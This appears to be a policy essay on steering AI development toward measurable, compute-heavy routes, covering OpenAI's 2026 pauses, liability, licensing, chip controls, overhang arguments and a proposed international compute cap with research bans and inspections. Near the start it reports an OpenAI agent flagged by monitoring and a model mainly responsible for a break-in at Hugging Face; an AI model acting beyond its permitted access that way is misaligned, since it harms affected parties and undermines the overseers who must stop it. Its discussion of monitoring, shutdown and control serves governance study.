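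Measurement made this pause possible, though the trigger was not a capability score. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took about two and a half hours. That seems slow by the standard OpenAI had published in August, under which staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm on a serious alert within 30 minutes.

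OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what changed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its leading models without an internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes address the specific faults that the incidents revealed.

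In 2026, OpenAI's capability tests mostly led it to add safeguards, while its incidents led it to stop work. An incident is harder to explain away than a score, and engineers can learn from it what to fix. The 2026 incidents were mild enough to learn from, but that was partly luck. Companies can't rely on incidents for warning, because the first one might be a catastrophe.

OpenAI's rivals did not follow the August pause with pauses of their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The leading companies did sign a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The September pause lasted eleven days, about a tenth of the time METR's time horizon takes to double, which is a small loss unless rivals are very close.

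OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to a summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate, and perplexity would be one measure of when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet proposed a number for the first threshold or said what evidence would be enough to pass it.

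## Can development be steered onto the more measurable path?

The shared checks that OpenAI proposes would apply only to developers regulators already know about, and most tools for steering AI have the same limitation. A rule that raises costs for these developers slows the measurable route but not any hidden one, so it could make the hidden route more likely to succeed first.

### What each tool does to the hidden route

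Research funding helps the favoured route without taking anything away from its rivals. It can matter a lot where private money is scarce, as in brain emulation, but much less where it is plentiful, as in AI. The £59 million British programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees is worth less than 1 per cent of the roughly $9 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2025.

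Buyers can reward measurability. A government, for example, could buy AI systems only from suppliers whose training compute an inspector has confirmed, or only systems whose reasoning people can read. But purchasing rules cover only what companies sell. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so no such rule would have applied to it.

In principle, liability makes developers pay for harm whichever route they took. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises a plan called *Keep the Future Human*, which would increase liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In practice, liability puts more pressure on large companies, because nobody can collect more than a developer owns. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage,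 a company that can pay in full faces an expected cost of $100 million, while a start-up with $10 million in assets faces only $100,000.

Licensing can slow the wrong developers most. *A Narrow Path* also proposes requiring licences based on compute thresholds, but a developer that found a more efficient method could avoid this requirement too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. That would work only for efficient methods that regulators hear about.

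Some hardware controls favour the measurable route. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Small buyers could still use AI, but the chips would stay in a few large buildings that inspectors can find. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would also help keep the number of factories small.

Limits on research are the only tool here that acts directly on the hidden route. They are also the hardest to enforce.

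### The case for staying with compute-heavy AI

Steering is easier when developers already prefer the route a government wants them to take. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that compute makes up a large share of leading AI developers' costs. It also cites the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that breakthroughs since the 1950s had come more often from simple methods with more compute than from attempts to build in human knowledge. If that pattern holds, the compute-heavy route is also the most likely to succeed, and a government only has to keep developers on it.

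This route is expensive, and it depends on a small number of suppliers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, and that probably only two or three plants can make the processors in most of those chips. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

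Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason to continue in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that starting sooner would probably make the transition to advanced AI slower, because there would be less hardware overhang. If developers use chips as they become available, the supply of hardware limits how far each advance can go. If they wait, chips accumulate, and whoever resumes first can scale up very quickly.

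Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If developers stopped training larger models for two years while the stock kept growing at that rate, they would have about 11 times as much computing power and could use two years of growth in a single step.

This calculation assumes that people would keep buying chips at the same rate. Many AI companies would presumably order fewer if they couldn't train larger models, and governments could limit chip production at the same time. Altman's argument also supports using existing hardware, not building more of it. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which could make a later overhang much larger.

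### Bostrom's case against more hardware

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that faster progress in hardware is probably bad overall. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought abundant hardware would make it easier to build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It would also enlarge the overhang, leaving people less time to respond and making it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and he expected them to care less about safety. He did see one advantage in a very fast transition, because it would make a single actor more likely to end up in control.

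Altman and Bostrom both treat an overhang as dangerous, but Altman would use the chips as they arrive, while Bostrom would prefer fewer chips. Which remedy is better depends largely on the method that eventually produces the dangerous capability. If it is today's method on a larger scale, using chips as they arrive prevents a sudden jump. If it is a new method that needs far less hardware, it could run on the chips that run today's models, so the money invested in the visible route would also have paid for the hidden route's hardware. Nvidia had sold at least 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for 13,000 separate projects using a method that needed 1,000 chips.

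### A method that needs very little compute

Steven Byrnes, who also supports mapping the brain's wiring, argued in 2025 that such a method exists and that researchers haven't found it yet. His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, yet people with essentially the same brain design as their ancestors on the African savannah invented science and space rockets. Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm, which large language models lack. He guesses that once somebody finds this algorithm, training a system with human-level ability from scratch will take something like one gaming graphics card.

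Progress towards this algorithm would be hard to recognise. Byrnes expects it to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their work online. An incomplete theory might produce nothing impressive, so test scores could stay low until the theory was nearly finished. Like Ufimtsev's book on radar, the research would be public but give most people no warning.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against large language models could help the people looking for an alternative, because they can say they dislike those models too. Laws that apply only to large training runs could have a similar effect.

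His hardware estimate may allow for too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. An AI system may not need to store every connection, but a single card still looks optimistic.

Even a weaker version of the argument would be a problem for the strategy. By one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, which is less than a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. That much compute would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many organisations can afford experiments of that size, and the cost is falling.

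The best evidence for a low-compute method would be a small system that learned unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as a person needs, without first training on huge amounts of human writing. A theory of the cortex that engineers could turn into a useful program would also count. Decades of brain research have not produced such a theory, but this is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because a simple idea can take a long time to find.

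Byrnes's claims about large language models are easier to test, and the evidence since 2025 has mostly gone against them. He expected the models' abilities to level off at existing human knowledge, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which required original security research. Byrnes also set a harder test, whether AI can found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help.

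But even if large models pass that test, a much cheaper method could still exist. Models that are good at research might also find it sooner than people would.

### A treaty to cap compute

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would cap the compute used in AI development at a fixed amount, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced most of the detailed research on how such a cap could fail. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

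Under the newer proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. The table shows its main limits.

| Activity | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Grok 4 used roughly 500 times as much |
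| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

Companies could keep running existing models. Inspectors would have continuous access to the data centres to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

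Keeping the chips in use shortens the warning time. A country that left the agreement could start a large training run almost at once, and a site as big as Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter warning time so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

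### Why the cap also restricts research

The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, AI methods improve steadily. Second, they sometimes improve suddenly; Ho and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Third, approaches other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less compute, as Byrnes expects.

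Steady progress would be enough to undermine the cap. If efficiency triples each year, then after about two and a half years one chip can do what 16 could do at the start. The limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one to give the same protection. Sixteen H100s, too few to require monitoring, could already do 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, the human-lifetime estimate, in about seven months.

The cap would slow research to some extent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025) estimated how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He examined 36 improvements used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the improvements would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹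 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under an hour.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so developing an improvement often took more compute than reported. But researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully. The compute used in such papers has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, a cap equivalent to 1,000 H100s could slow research in 2028. He still concludes that a cap on compute alone is unlikely to slow it dramatically.

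A lasting cap could also change what researchers look for. As Gundlach and colleagues found, many past improvements have worked best at large scale. This may be a fact about AI, or it may be because developers expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that could use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with a simple formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

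Here A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T is fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further adds nothing. A cap on compute would then eventually stop progress.

Under the second possibility, developers facing a long-term limit would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. The limit would then encourage the kind of progress that is hardest to see, much as SALT I limited missile launchers but left both sides free to add warheads.

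The research ban would deal with this if governments could enforce it. But a ban broad enough to cover every route could also stop emulation. Scher and colleagues say they might eventually restrict brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if that work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. One measurable route might then remain open only because governments had closed another.

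### Why research is harder to check than chips

Inspectors can look for the power and equipment that a large data centre needs, but a research project may need only a few skilled people and a cluster too small to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

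There are fairly few people to watch. Leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could be based at AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have been at power plants since 1978. For undeclared sites, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets countries demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in a member state, though no country has ever done so.

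Large clusters would also help inspectors catch secret research. Somebody who found a better method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on many more, and inspectors could examine the code of every training run in a monitored data centre for unfamiliar methods. They could test new models too. If compute and methods are not changing, capability should not change either, so an unexplained rise in scores would suggest that somebody broke the rules. Neither check would catch a group that kept the method and the resulting model on hidden chips.

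A ban would discourage many people even without perfect enforcement. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 16-fold gain in efficiency that now takes two and a half years would take between 25 and 250 years. That delay would be a large benefit, but it assumes that progress stays gradual, and a single major discovery could eliminate it.

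AI that does research makes enforcement much harder. Watching a few thousand experts is useful while a secret project needs to hire some of them. Once AI can do their work, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. When Scher and colleagues published their proposal in 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously have this ability. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. Under an agreement reached now, inspectors would therefore have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as the training of new ones. People may object less to inspectors reading an AI system's work than their own, but the inspectors would have to find nearly all of the relevant chips.

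### When steering could work

Steering has the most effect when the contest between routes is close. Suppose the measurable route carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the hidden one carries 30 per cent, and each has an even chance of arriving first. The overall risk is then 20 per cent. Raising the measurable route's chance of arriving first to 70 per cent lowers it to 16 per cent. But if the measurable route starts with only a 2 per cent chance, doubling that chance lowers the overall risk by just 0.4 percentage points. Emulation is now in roughly that position. Compute-heavy AI is well ahead of any known rival, so the task there is to keep a rival from overtaking it.

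The benefit also depends on weak spillover, meaning that work on the favoured route does little to help the other. In the same example, suppose that steering leaves so many spare chips that the risk of the hidden route rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The overall risk is then 20.5 per cent, slightly worse than without steering. Emulation has a similar problem, since work on it can help develop brain-like AI. The problem may be worse for compute-heavy AI, which supplies both the chips and the automated researchers that could develop a method needing less compute.

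Having few developers also helps. In the earlier example of twenty laboratories, each with a 5 per cent chance of taking the hidden route, the chance that at least one takes it would fall from about 64 to 14 per cent if there were only three laboratories. There are few leading developers today because compute is expensive, so each gain in efficiency makes it harder to keep the number small.

Finally, rivals have to agree, preferably before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and Barnett notes that no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next developer to catch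 up within a couple of years.
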